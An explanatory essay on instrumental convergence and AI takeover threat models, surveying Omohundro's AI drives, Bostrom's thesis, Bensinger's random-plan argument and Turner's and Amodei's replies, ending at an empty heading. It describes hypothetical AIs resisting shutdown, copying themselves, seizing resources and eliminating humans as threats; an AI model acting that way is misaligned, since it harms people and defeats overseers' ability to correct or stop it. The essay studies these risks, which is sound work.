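# Why plans for hard goals tend to gather resources and remove threats

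## The claim and its terms

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that the same intermediate steps help toward most goals. Writers on AI risk call a step that helps toward almost any goal a *convergent instrumental strategy*. Their usual examples are gathering resources, gaining control and removing whatever could interfere. *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) on what very capable artificial agents would do, gives the example of filing a tax return, which helps with almost any aim a person can have in a modern society. Someone who wants to raise a family and someone who wants to write a history of Portugal both file because trouble with the tax office would get in their way.

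The strong form of the claim has two parts. The first is that plans for achieving very hard goals tend to include gathering resources and removing threats. The second is that the danger lies in finding such a plan, whether or not the system that finds it is self-aware, has desires or resembles an agent in any other way. Bensinger (2023) combines the two parts in an argument about a plan drawn at random, in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. If he is right, building a machine without a self is not enough to make it safe.

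Bensinger uses *plan* to mean a sequence of actions that pushes the world toward some state. He counts thoughts and text outputs as actions, so a page of advice can be part of a plan. A *hard-to-reach state* is one that few action sequences bring about. For example, a world with one more cup of tea is easy to reach, but nearly every sequence of actions that anyone could write down fails to produce a world with *whole-brain emulation*, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. A *planner* is whatever selects a plan, whether a search procedure, a trained model, a person or an organisation.

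### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom credits the pioneering work on the subject to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies. They would model their own workings and improve themselves. They would make their goals explicit as a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how desirable it is, and come to behave roughly like the rational agent of economics. They would protect the utility function from alteration and the means of measuring it from corruption. They would also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Designers could therefore work against them, although he thought it hopeless to try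 to stop such systems from improving themselves.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his conference presentation, Omohundro (2009) considers a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play when it is switched off, so actions that lead to a shutdown score badly on its utility function. More space, time, matter and energy allow more chess, so actions that acquire them score well. Omohundro predicts that the robot would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal. It would do this without malice, because its utility function counts only games of chess and gives no weight to the people who get hurt. Much of the resulting behavior would look like routine engineering. For example, Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes such systems storing their data redundantly, spreading it over several locations and hardening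 their computer security.

Omohundro argues that a machine that inspects its own design has a reason to make its preferences consistent, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will go round the circle for ever, paying for each trip and never ending up better off. By a theorem of economics, a system without such inconsistencies acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Bostrom finds the argument less convincing, because an agent that refuses to bet, or does not expect to meet anybody clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies, loses little by keeping them.

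Ordinary chess programs do not resist being unplugged. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that they could not, however much computing power they had. Programmers define such a program's goal relative to a search space, the set of options the algorithm looks through, and a chess program's search space contains only chess moves. This seems right about chess programs, and Bensinger makes much the same observation about AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, which considers sequences of board positions rather than sequences of states of the physical universe. But Omohundro had defined his systems as ones that take actions in the world. The objection narrows the claim to planners whose options include acting on things like plugs, guards and bank accounts.

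Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend), narrows the claim a little further. According to the article, a system will not find "acquire more computing power" useful unless it can represent that it is a program and that it does better with more computing power. The one exception is that if extra computing power happens to arrive and results improve, training may reinforce whatever behaviour brought it in, even if the system lacks this understanding.

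Bostrom turned the list into a thesis. He names self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources, and he adds in his conclusion that an agent would often have reason to eliminate potential threats. His definition makes two different claims, joined by the word "implying". The first is that certain instrumental values are convergent in that attaining them makes an agent more likely to reach its goal, across many different goals and situations. The second is a prediction that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

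The forecast that an agent will take a helpful step depends on four conditions. First, the agent must notice that the step would help. Bostrom therefore ties the thesis to intelligence, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice. Second, the benefit must justify what the agent gives up for it. Bostrom's own exception is the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it now needs less. Third, the step must be better than the alternatives. In Arbital's example, a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco is better than staying at home, but someone else is selling one for $400. Arbital concludes that "acquire resources" is general enough to survive this test, while "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" probably is not. Fourth, nothing else the agent cares about may outweigh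 the gain. A person who treasures a particular oak will not cut it down for the wood, however many other possible goals would favour doing so.

These are three separate questions: what would help a plan succeed, what most successful plans contain, and what a given planner will choose. Evidence on one is often weak evidence on the others.

Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist, whereas people fill in tax forms without having a drive to do so. Arbital makes the same point with the absurd inference that people on aeroplanes must enjoy buying tickets, since they have all bought one. They bought tickets because they wanted to get somewhere. Similarly, a strong chess program appears to protect its pawns, but it will give one away when that leads to checkmate. The pattern comes from choosing moves by their results, and the program needs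 no separate component for protecting pawns. This is the main reason for leaving self-awareness out of the explanation, though it still assumes a planner that chooses by results.

### Predicting the win and not the moves

We may be able to predict what a much more capable planner will achieve even if we cannot foresee the individual steps it will take. Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, illustrates this with chess in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He could not predict what move Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, would make in a given position, because if he could, he would play as well as Kasparov. Nor could he say how Kasparov's moves would differ from an ordinary grandmaster's, since his best guess for both players would be whatever move looked best to him. Yet he could say with some confidence that the game would end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov.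 He compares this to being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city, where a passenger can predict the arrival without being able to predict any of the turns.

We can predict the outcome of a plan without predicting its steps if we know what the planner is aiming at and have reason to think it is good enough to get there. Unpredictable steps alone are not evidence of success. A reader of Yudkowsky's companion essay *Expected Creative Surprises* pointed out that an opponent who moves at random is just as hard to predict, and he will probably lose. The odds at each bounce are enough to work out that a pinball reaches the bottom, as a reader of *Belief in Intelligence* noted, but to predict that Kasparov will win, we have to know that he is trying to win.

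Instrumental convergence involves a harder prediction, because the goal is now unknown as well. Suppose the passenger does not know where the driver is heading. The passenger can no longer predict where the car will arrive, but if the tank is nearly empty, a stop for petrol is still likely. Arbital makes a similar argument about a highly capable player of an immensely complicated game who must choose at the outset between "gather more resources later" and "never gather any more resources". An onlooker who could not predict a single later move may reasonably expect the player to keep the option of gathering. Bostrom likewise limits his thesis to predicting that the agent will pursue the instrumental values, not which particular actions it will take to pursue them.

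Unlike the Kasparov bet, the petrol bet is a good bet only if the journey is long. A driver going to the end of the street will not stop for petrol, and neither will one who has promised to be home in five minutes. Bets about the intermediate steps of a plan depend on assumptions about the goal and the planner, even when the goal isn't named.

### Most goals, or most successful plans

The most common confusion about instrumental convergence concerns the word "most", which refers to a share of goals. Across many different goals, it is the share for which a given kind of planner would choose a plan that includes the step in question. Arbital sketches such a count over all computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that can serve as a utility function and that a realistic amount of computing power can handle. For a utility function U, the best policy is the π that maximises E[U | π], the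 expected value of U given that policy. A class of strategies X is convergent if, for at least 90 per cent of these functions, the best policy that anyone could find falls inside X. Arbital describes the 90 per cent threshold as arbitrary, and nobody there carried out the count; the test is only whether the result looks true on reflection.

Another claim is that most plans that would achieve a given hard goal are dangerous. The AI researcher Alex Turner named this *success-conditioned convergence*. Bensinger's argument is about plans in this sense, although he used the older name. The field's mathematical theorems are about goals, not plans.

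Either claim can hold without the other. Suppose there are ten goals, each with a hundred plans that would achieve it, and for every goal only the most reliable plan involves seizing a power station. A planner that always takes the most reliable plan will seize the station whichever goal it has, so instrumental convergence holds for that planner, even though 99 per cent of successful plans don't involve the seizure. Now suppose that for one of the goals, all but the most reliable of the hundred plans include the seizure. Success-conditioned convergence holds for that goal, but the same planner would not seize the station if given that goal.

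Adding idle steps to any successful plan yields endless other successful plans, so "most plans" has no clear meaning until we specify how much each plan counts. Bensinger weights plans by length. Under *length weighting*, shorter plans get more probability, and in the usual version the weight halves with every extra bit of description. A plan that takes ten more bits to describe than another therefore counts for about a thousandth as much. If safe plans have many extra clauses about what to leave alone, they will count for very little. Whether real planners have a similar preference for short plans is a separate question.

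How a planner selects a plan matters as much as which plans are available. Suppose the best plan for some hard goal succeeds nine times in ten, and the best safe plan seven times in ten. The *alignment tax* is the success probability lost by keeping to safe plans, here 20 percentage points. A *success maximiser* picks the plan most likely to reach the goal and weighs nothing else, so it would reject the safe plan even if the gap were a tenth of a point. For example, a success maximiser sent to San Francisco would buy tickets for two flights in case one failed to leave. A *satisficer* accepts the first plan it finds that is good enough. If six times in ten is good enough, either plan will do, and the result depends on which it finds first. When dangerous plans greatly outnumber safe ones, a satisficer may well find a dangerous one first, unless its search favours safe plans. Turner's objection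 to the strong claim starts from his view that counting plans cannot predict behaviour without an assumption about how the planner selects among them.

This report tests the claim against nine cases. Each specifies a goal, and either a planner or a way of sampling plans, clearly enough to show which sense of "most" the case supports. Thought experiments and formal models can show what follows from given assumptions. Human projects can show what some successful plans for hard goals have contained, and incidents and experiments can show what particular AI systems chose in particular settings.

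## A random plan for inventing whole-brain emulation

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger imagines someone carrying out a plan drawn at random from those that would succeed in inventing fast-running whole-brain emulation. He expects this to kill all humans "with very high probability". If he is right, the deaths come from what the task requires, not from an author's malice or wish to survive, because nobody wrote the plan on purpose.

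The lottery starts with every plan that can be written in an existing formal language, such as a programming language. Almost all of them are gibberish, and most of the rest achieve nothing in particular. Each plan gets a weight that falls with its length. Bensinger doesn't say how fast it should fall, but under the usual rule, which halves the weight for each added bit, a 1,000-bit plan has a weight of 2^−1000, or about one part in 10^301. Conditioning on success then removes every plan that would not produce whole-brain emulation. The remaining plans keep their relative weights, which set the odds of the draw. One plan is drawn, and pressing a button executes it.

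Nobody could run this lottery, because it would mean testing far more plans than there are atoms in the observable universe. It is meant to isolate how much we learn about a plan just from knowing that it works. Bensinger specifies that this is all we know. If we also knew that a cautious team of neuroscientists had written the plan, we would expect a different result. He thinks his conclusion sounds wrong to people because humans wrote most of the impressive plans they have seen, and humans' values and ways of thinking overlap a great deal.

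One reader objected that push-button science would be dangerous simply because it removes the reviews and checks that make human science safe. Their absence explains why a bad plan would go ahead, but not why the plan would be bad.

Bensinger argues that whole-brain emulation is so hard that a plan for inventing it will usually involve acquiring a lot of knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things. The plan is also more likely to work if it gathers as many resources as possible and eliminates potential threats. People are both a resource and a threat, because our bodies contain usable matter, we need food, water, air and sunlight that could be used for other things, and we might build a rival AI that carries out some other plan.

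The new knowledge and technology explain how a plan could kill everyone, but not why it would. Someone who can simulate a brain could presumably do a good deal of harm with that knowledge, as could a hospital pharmacist with theirs, but being able to do harm doesn't give either of them a reason to. Most of the argument therefore depends on the claim that plans for hard goals tend to gather resources and remove threats.

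Bensinger concludes that the danger is "in the task itself" and not in some complicated feature of an agent. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that this framing obscures the central worry, agents that try to achieve goals, while a commenter whom Bensinger calls John defended it. Bensinger claims that the vast majority of successful plans are lethal, but not all of them. A reply under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, apparently his, answers a reader who had brought up airliners and microprocessors, and calls it "pretty trivial" to get good outcomes when humans build whole-brain emulation themselves. Both sides accept that safe plans exist but disagree about how much of the weight those plans have.

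### Counting plans of different lengths

Even if seizing resources makes a plan more likely to work, it doesn't follow that plans that seize resources have most of the weight. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* tried to reconstruct the missing step. A plan that takes control of everything has plenty of slack, so many slightly different versions of it would also succeed, while a plan without slack may fail after one small change. Lethal plans would then outnumber the others because each has more working variants. But the weights also depend on length, and the commenter pointed out that a fully worked-out plan for taking over the world might easily be longer than a modest plan that also works.

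Some invented numbers show how these two effects trade off. Call a plan *narrow* if it uses what the task needs and leaves everything else alone, and suppose that a seizing plan is ten bits longer than a narrow one. One seizing plan then has 1/1,024 of the weight of one narrow plan. If there are 5,000 working seizing plans for every working narrow plan, the seizing plans together have 5,000/1,024, or about 4.9, times the weight of the narrow ones. That is about 83 per cent of the total. With 500 seizing plans for every narrow one, they have only about 33 per cent. In general, if seizing plans are k bits longer and there are N of them for each narrow plan, their share of the weight is

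N / (N + 2^k),

and they have the majority when N is greater than 2^k.

The answer is very sensitive to numbers that nobody knows. Suppose the seizing plans needed 20 more bits than the narrow plans, instead of ten. Even with 5,000 seizing plans for every narrow one, they would then have only about half of one per cent of the weight. The additional ten bits are little more than one typed character.

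On the other hand, there are more long texts than short ones. Ten extra bits allow 1,024 times as many possible texts. If the same fraction of texts were working plans at both lengths, there would be 1,024 working seizing plans for every working narrow plan, and the two kinds would have equal weight. So length alone doesn't determine which kind has the majority. Seizing plans have it if the fraction of longer texts that are working seizing plans is greater than the fraction of shorter texts that are working narrow plans. The argument from slack is meant to show this. It seems plausible for a goal as hard as whole-brain emulation, but that falls well short of the "very high probability" Bensinger claims, and he doesn't estimate either fraction.

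The choice of language also affects which plans are short. A short command for "take control of" would shorten plans that seize things, as one for "touch nothing else" would shorten narrow plans. Bensinger says that any existing formal language will do, so he must expect an imbalance large enough to outweigh such differences.

So far we have assumed that every plan either works or doesn't. More often we would know only the chance that a plan works, and conditioning on success would multiply the plan's weight by that chance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a seizing plan works 95 per cent of the time and a narrow plan 60 per cent. Conditioning on success then favours the seizing plan by a factor of 95/60, or about 1.6, which offsets less than one bit of the seizing plan's extra length. If narrow plans worked only once in a million tries, the factor would be 950,000, which would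 offset about twenty bits.

Bensinger's case is therefore much stronger if narrow plans almost always fail. He picked a superhumanly hard goal, and a narrow plan for reaching it may well run into an obstacle it can't overcome. But nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so we have no successes from which to estimate how often narrow plans fail.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that plans must also be feasible and efficient. An AI that doesn't believe it can overpower humanity will not plan to do so, and one that expects a fight to use up a lot of resources will get what it needs some other way. In the lottery, conditioning on success already removes every takeover that would fail. The objection still affects the count, because the better people are at defending themselves, the fewer plans to seize things will succeed. Another reader compared a new AI on a company's servers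 to a naked human among wolves, who would not do very well despite being far more intelligent. The number of ways to seize things depends heavily on what the plan's executor starts with, and an executor that controls an army has many more than one that starts with a text window.

### Short plans that build another planner

A plan that leads to a takeover may also be short, because it can leave the details to an AI. One commenter agreed with Bensinger that a random successful plan would be dangerous, but mostly because they expected such plans to amount to "run this program on your cluster, then do what it says". The program would be a very capable AI that would work out the brain scanning and everything else by itself. The commenter expected this AI to take over the world, though not necessarily to kill everyone.

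If so, the ten-bit handicap in the invented example could become an advantage, because a narrow plan that spells out the neuroscience would be much longer than a few lines of code that start a powerful search. But the commenter thought this made Bensinger's argument mostly circular. The plan is dangerous because it builds a dangerous AI, but the argument was supposed to settle whether such an AI would be dangerous. They added that the strange space of very short programs is a poor guide to how AI will go in practice.

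Bensinger replied that the argument isn't circular but has an extra step. He wrote that most short random plans that succeed at a hard enough task kill us, and that it is useful but not crucial to know whether they do it by building an AI or by building an AI that builds another. That is a fair answer to the question of whether to press the button, but a less convincing defence of the claim that the danger is in the task and not in the agent. In this version, people die because the plan creates a planner, whose actions depend on how it chooses among its own plans.

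### Replacing the draw with a choice

Real planners don't choose plans at random. The commenter who raised the problem of length suspected that Bensinger was tacitly assuming an AI that maximises the probability of success, and that all the danger came from this assumption.

In the same invented example, the seizing plan works 95 per cent of the time and the narrow one works 60 per cent of the time. A success maximiser that knows of both will choose the seizing plan, however long the plans are and however many there are of each kind. It would do so even if there were only one seizing plan among a million narrow ones, provided it found that plan.

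A satisficer that accepts any plan above 50 per cent takes the first such plan it meets. If it meets acceptable plans in the proportions of the length-weighted example, it will seize 83 per cent of the time when there are 5,000 seizing plans for every narrow one, and 33 per cent of the time when there are 500. If the threshold rises to 70 per cent, the narrow plan no longer qualifies, so the satisficer takes a seizing plan. A planner that refuses to seize anything would take the narrow plan and accept an alignment tax of 35 percentage points.

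The facts about the task are the same in all of these cases, but the behaviour differs. Choosing a plan at random is another way of selecting one, and in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026), Alex Turner objects that weighting plans by length is itself an assumption about how AIs select plans.

Bensinger appears to have answered the point about satisficers in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, which argues that sufficiently powerful optimisation behaves like maximising for practical purposes, and that this is dangerous whenever the thing being maximised leaves out what people value. He discusses milder planners in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), a restatement he wrote after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion. He writes that limiting how hard an AI tries may cripple it,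 and that planners that look mild often prefer to build or become planners that are not. Developers could try to make an AI that wants to stay mild, but he regards this as an unusually difficult case of giving an AI the right values, because mildness gets in the way of being effective.

The worry about building a stronger planner does apply to a simple satisficer. If its bar is a 50 per cent chance of success, the plan "build a success maximiser and let it do the work" may easily meet it. The satisficer has no particular reason to prefer or avoid this plan over the narrow one, so its choice again depends on the order of its search. Bensinger has therefore shown that a low bar is not a safeguard by itself, but not that a planner with a low bar will end up maximising.

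In the restatement, Bensinger repeats that convergence holds for the action sequences themselves. But he also supports his first premise with the claim that an AI able to reason about all the hard sciences as well as humans do will, by default, behave as if it had goals, meaning it will select outputs that competently steer the world toward particular states. It needn't be conscious, have a model of itself or have only one goal. This idea of an agent assumes much less than the one he rejects, but it is still a claim about how the system chooses its outputs.

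### Whether machine learning resembles the draw

The lottery is relevant to real AI systems only if they produce plans in a similar way. Bensinger next claims that the products of machine learning will, in the ways that matter, resemble random plans more closely than they resemble the plans of "a civilization of human von Neumanns". John von Neumann was a mathematician famous for his ability, so the comparison is with extremely clever humans.

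In a footnote, Bensinger grants that neither is a particularly good approximation for machine-learning systems. He argues that most real-life plans feel safe to us because they are weak or because they come from human brains, which share a common psychology. He expects AI systems to lack that psychology and not to stay weak forever.

Bensinger isn't reassured by training a system to imitate people. He argues that something can model humans well without being like a human, just as a weather model need not be a cloud, and that most ways of being superhumanly good at imitation would involve some complex and alien process. One commenter replied that we could ask the system how it predicts a human would carry out the task, and then follow that plan. On this view, Bensinger would have to show that plans of this kind are dangerous, and they are very different from the set of all plans that work.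 The suggestion seems sound for tasks that people already know how to do. But nobody has a working plan for whole-brain emulation that a system could imitate, and Bensinger stresses that new science takes a system outside the situations it was trained on.

Counting possibilities can predict an event well even when other outcomes are possible. A commenter on Turner's essay gave the example of two equal containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. Very few arrangements of the particles put more than 55 per cent of them on one side, so whoever closes the door will fail to trap that many. A device that tracked the particles and moved the door extremely fast could do it, but the count is still a good first explanation of why an ordinary person can't. The commenter left open whether AI is a similar case. The count works for gas because collisions shuffle the particles without favouring either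 side. The lottery would be as informative about AI only if training favoured harmful or harmless plans about as little as collisions favour one side of the door.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope, replying on Twitter to a draft of the post, called Bensinger's intuition about *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) "wildly wrong". SGD is the usual method for training a neural network. It adjusts the network's numerical weights in many small steps, each of which tends to reduce the *loss*, a measure of the network's errors on the training data. Many settings of the weights give a low loss, and Pope denied that SGD does anything like sampling at random from all of them. He added that human plans count against Bensinger, because human brains also came out of a search process and, by Bensinger's own account, their plans don't look like random ones.

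Bensinger copied this reply into the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* without answering it, and other readers continued the argument. One doubted the paper Pope cited, and added that even if the paper was right, it showed only that SGD favours some low-loss settings over others, which makes SGD random sampling with a different bias. Another maintained that SGD gives results much like those of a cruder method, re-initialising a network at random until its loss is low.

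The comparison with a random draw has some research behind it. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, asked whether SGD is special in finding good settings, meaning ones that are accurate on new examples. They deliberately trained small networks to fit 11 training examples but fail on five test examples, which showed that bad low-loss settings exist, although ordinary training gives little sign of them. The alternative they considered is the *volume hypothesis*, on which good settings take up much more of the space of possible weights than bad ones, so a random draw would usually find a good one too. But a network that is accurate on new examples can still write dangerous plans.

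In a fuller answer, Pope argued that one can describe any training process as biased random sampling, so the description predicts nothing until somebody specifies the bias. He asked why a preference for short texts in a formal language should describe SGD well, or any better than it describes human learning. Another commenter distinguished a preference for short plans from a preference for simple models of the world, which a system then uses to generate plans. The preference for simple models seems more relevant to trained networks, and it doesn't imply that the plans will be short.

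The commenter dxu asked whether it was enough to know that the biases of networks and brains differ, without describing the difference exactly, since an arbitrary bias is unlikely to produce the kinds of plans that people make. Pope did not think this was clear. He pointed out that biases also differ between humans without making all humans fatally opposed to one another, and that training on human data gives networks somewhat human-like biases. He judged the evidence that brains and networks converge to be slightly to moderately stronger than the evidence against, and called the implications for AI safety murky.

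Another participant, who mostly agreed with dxu, suggested that Bensinger restate his argument to say that human plans have unusual features that come from human biology and culture, that large networks will lack those features, and that instrumental convergence makes the difference dangerous. This version does not depend on drawing a plan at random, but it needs evidence about how far training on human writing gives networks those features. The participant acknowledged such training as the one source of hope. A commenter who thought that language models are very like human minds agreed that this likeness would not make them safe, since humans often conflict with one another too.

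Neither side of the dispute about SGD mentioned that training and Bensinger's lottery select different things. The lottery keeps plans that would produce whole-brain emulation, while training keeps networks that do well on their training data, and those networks then write the plans. Even if SGD drew perfectly at random from all low-loss networks, it would not be drawing at random from all successful plans. A network that has learned to predict human writing may write plans that are cautious, useless or both. Training resembles the lottery more closely when developers reward a system for completing hard tasks regardless of what it does along the way, because training then selects for little besides success.

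## The same task given to two different planners

In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Alex Turner argues that we can't predict danger from the set of possible plans without also saying how the planner picks one. He was answering Zack M. Davis, who had claimed in a group discussion that instrumental convergence is a fact about reality and the space of possible plans, not about AI psychology. Turner treats Bensinger's argument about a random plan as a more detailed version of Davis's claim.

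Turner uses *AI psychology* to mean anything that affects how an AI computes its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and search algorithm. One commenter worried that the word suggests a humanlike mind. Turner agreed at first but later decided he liked the word. Another commenter pointed out that the definition seems to cover even a perfect filter that blocks every unsafe action, which isn't what most people mean by psychology.

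This definition is so wide that it's close to a truism that psychology affects which plan an AI picks. Turner's claim is therefore very hard to refute, but we learn little from it about how likely a dangerous plan is. He acknowledges this, writing that he is not arguing that very capable AI would be safe, or that it wouldn't tend to select dangerous plans.

### A hallway with fruit at both ends

Turner imagines standing in the middle of a long hallway with only a few minutes to spare. A one-way door at one end leads to baskets of bananas, and a one-way door at the other end leads to crates of apples. He can have a banana or an apple, or stay where he is, but he can't have both fruits because he can't come back through either door. The layout of the building fixes these options and the trade-off between them, whatever he wants and however cleverly he thinks. But to predict which door he takes,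 we need to know something about him.

We can also predict some things without knowing anything about him. If we learn only that he ended up with some fruit, we know he can't get back to the hallway, because every way of getting fruit involves going through a one-way door. We still can't tell whether he is eating a banana. Similarly, if Bensinger is right that the vast majority of successful plans are lethal, but not all of them, then knowing only that a plan succeeded isn't enough to be certain that it was dangerous.

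Turner represents the missing information as a *plan-generating function*, f, which takes the set of possible plans and returns one of them. He thinks that people who say the danger is in the task are tacitly assuming this function:

f_pure-success(Plans) = the plan p in Plans with the highest SuccessProbability(p).

This is the success maximiser. A second function, f_safe-success, works under a safety constraint, which Turner assumes is correct for the sake of argument. f_safe-success never returns a dangerous plan, but it succeeds less often than the success maximiser.

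The accusation doesn't quite fit Bensinger, because his lottery draws at random from the successful plans and may well miss the most reliable one. But Turner's objection to length weighting also applies to the lottery, since the weighting is just another choice of f. An AI that is averse to lying will choose a different plan from an AI that hates people, even if both plans work. Turner adds that his earlier theorems about power-seeking also depend on assumptions about how a decision-maker turns goals into actions.

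### What a 35-point gap settles

In the earlier invented example, the unrestricted plan works 95 per cent of the time and the safe one 60 per cent. The difference, an alignment tax of 35 percentage points, depends on things like how much equipment the job needs and how well other people guard theirs, and is the same whether the planner is kind or cruel.

Whether a planner accepts the safe plan's lower chance of success depends on how much it minds the harm that the unrestricted plan causes. Suppose it gives success a value of 1 and subtracts an amount h for that harm. The unrestricted plan then scores 0.95 − h and the safe plan scores 0.60, so the planner chooses the safe plan whenever h is greater than 0.35. A success maximiser has an h of zero, so it always chooses the unrestricted plan. A planner that minds the harm half as much as it wants the result has an h of 0.5 and chooses the safe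 plan, even though this lowers its chance of success by 35 percentage points.

If the safe plan worked 1 per cent of the time, h would have to be greater than 0.94, but if it worked 94.9 per cent of the time, h would only have to be greater than 0.001. The tax therefore measures how much a planner would have to care about the harm, not how much it does care.

The safe plan's disadvantage can also shrink if the planner has time to try again. Suppose that a failed attempt does no damage and that each new attempt has the same independent chance of working. Four attempts at the safe plan then succeed at least once 97.4 per cent of the time, which is better than a single attempt at the dangerous plan. Four attempts at the dangerous plan would do even better, so a planner that maximises its chance of success would still choose it, but the gap is now less than three percentage points.

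The tax is at its maximum when a planner limited to safe plans has no chance of success. Turner's example is the task of "torturing everyone forever". He agrees that in such a case the danger is in the task, and the only way to avoid it is not to try. He also notes that neither Bensinger nor Davis claims that their examples are like this.

At the other extreme the tax is zero, because safe plans are easy to find and work as well as any others. Any danger then comes purely from the planner, as Turner says. But a zero tax doesn't protect us from a planner that is indifferent to harm. If a thousand dangerous plans and one safe plan all work 95 per cent of the time, a success maximiser that breaks ties at random will pick a dangerous plan 1,000 times out of 1,001. A planner with even the slightest preference for safety would pick the safe plan, with no loss in its chance of success.

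Most of the argument is about tasks between these extremes, where the result depends on both the tax and the planner. Turner contrasts Google's Gemini with "MechaHitler", a name that xAI's chatbot Grok used for itself in 2025. He suggests that an honest AI with an imperfect safety filter might reject a dangerous plan that would probably succeed and keep looking until it found a safe one that worked. He thinks MechaHitler would be less likely to do this. The comparison is an illustration, and he offers no experiment to support it.

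One reply is that companies will build success maximisers because these planners make more money. Turner answers in a footnote that this is an argument about economic competition, which again requires reasoning about how AIs trade safety against success. That's true, but if competition pushed every developer toward the same kind of planner, we could still predict the danger without examining any particular AI. The prediction would depend on how companies behave as well as on what the task requires.

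### The sliding door

In the strongest comment on Turner's essay, the commenter accepts that an AI's design matters in principle, but still finds it informative to consider the programs that would lead to a mind-uploading device within a month of being run. If most of these programs would also kill everyone, that might be a good first explanation of why a particular AI did so, even though safer programs exist.

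The commenter's comparison was a sliding door between two gas containers, with someone hoping to trap more than 55 per cent of the particles on the left. Suppose each particle is equally likely to be on either side. With 100 particles, this happens about one time in seven, and with 1,000, about one time in 1,400. With 10^22 particles, a little under half a litre of air, the odds against it are one followed by about 22 billion billion zeros.

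The commenter wrote that settling whether AI is like the gas requires better arguments than the observation that an AI could in principle favour safe plans.

Turner partly disagreed. He replied that, whatever the facts about programs turn out to be, it is wrong to blame the space of programs rather than the way we generate them. He allowed that psychology matters more for some tasks than for others, depending on the alignment tax, and suggested that the two might agree about that. The commenter agreed that deaths caused by such a program would reflect how people had generated it. But they thought it could also be fair to blame the space of programs, if we understand this to assume that all programs up to some length are equally likely, or that shorter ones are more likely. We make the same kind of assumption when we talk about the gas.

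Turner seems right about the wording, since the count depends on that assumption. But the commenter's question is more useful, and Turner's argument doesn't answer it.

Counting arrangements predicts how the gas behaves only if each particle is equally likely to be on either side, and even a modest bias would make the prediction wrong. If each particle had a 60 per cent chance of being on the left, the person would trap more than 55 per cent of them almost every time, even though the number of possible arrangements would be the same.

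A planner's mild preference for caution can offset a large majority of dangerous plans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million dangerous plans would succeed for every safe one, and that each plan has twenty steps. A planner that ignores danger will almost certainly pick a dangerous plan. Now suppose the planner favours the careful option two to one at every step, and the dangerous plans are careless at all twenty. Each dangerous plan is then 2^20, or about a million, times less likely to be picked than a safe one, so the planner has a roughly even chance of picking a safe plan.

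But if one careless step is enough to make a plan dangerous, many of the dangerous plans may be careful at every other step. The same preference makes each of those only half as likely as the safe plan, so it barely helps when there are many of them. A preference for careless steps also multiplies with each step. If careful steps tend to lower the chance of success, training that rewards only success will teach the planner to avoid them.

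So AI planning could resemble the gas even if planners somewhat preferred safe plans, as long as that preference was too weak to outweigh the count. We could test this by giving the same hard task to systems that developers had trained in very different ways. If nearly all of them chose dangerous plans, the count would be a good explanation. If the results varied widely with the training, we would learn more by studying the training. In a related comment elsewhere, Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who says he speaks only for himself, wrote that counting arguments are valid only if they are grounded in the neural network *prior*, meaning how probable each kind of network is to begin with.

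### Optimising hard for success

On his website, where he writes as TurnTrout, Turner says someone might reasonably make the weaker claim that optimising hard for success will by default produce AIs that select dangerous plans, largely because unsafe plans are so common. He calls this a conjecture and leaves it open.

The conjecture keeps much of Bensinger's practical worry, but it includes a claim about training that evidence could count against. The conjecture would be much less plausible if developers optimised hard for success and still got planners that accepted a large alignment tax. It also allows that a different kind of training could produce safer planners on the same tasks.

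In the same month, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, criticised an argument of this kind in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). As he describes it, developers train a model to reach many different goals, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug, in many different environments. Gaining power helps with all of these goals, so the model generalises from its training and comes to seek power, either for its own sake or as a means to each task it gets. It then does the same in the real world, at the expense of humans.

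Unlike Bensinger's lottery, this account explains how a planner comes to choose dangerous plans, which is what Turner asks for. Amodei objects that people treat "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as proof. He writes that working with AI systems for over a decade has made him somewhat sceptical of such theorising, because it is very hard to predict from first principles what a model will generalise from millions of environments.

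He objects most to a hidden assumption that models pursue a single, narrow goal and choose whatever means will achieve it. He says Anthropic's research has found them to be much more complicated. A model first picks up many humanlike motivations and *personas*, or characters, from a huge amount of human writing. Later training is believed to select among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal. It can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out the method from the goal. In Turner's terms, developers can train part of the plan-generating function directly.

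Amodei runs a company that sells these systems and is citing its own research, so he isn't neutral, but he still considers misalignment a real risk. He rejects only the view that it is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles. He says that the hidden assumptions should make us less worried about this story and more worried about behaviour that nobody has predicted. A model might copy the rebellious AIs in science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat all the other players. It might even seek power because it has a power-hungry personality, just as some people like the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve.

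### Does it matter how many things an AI wants?

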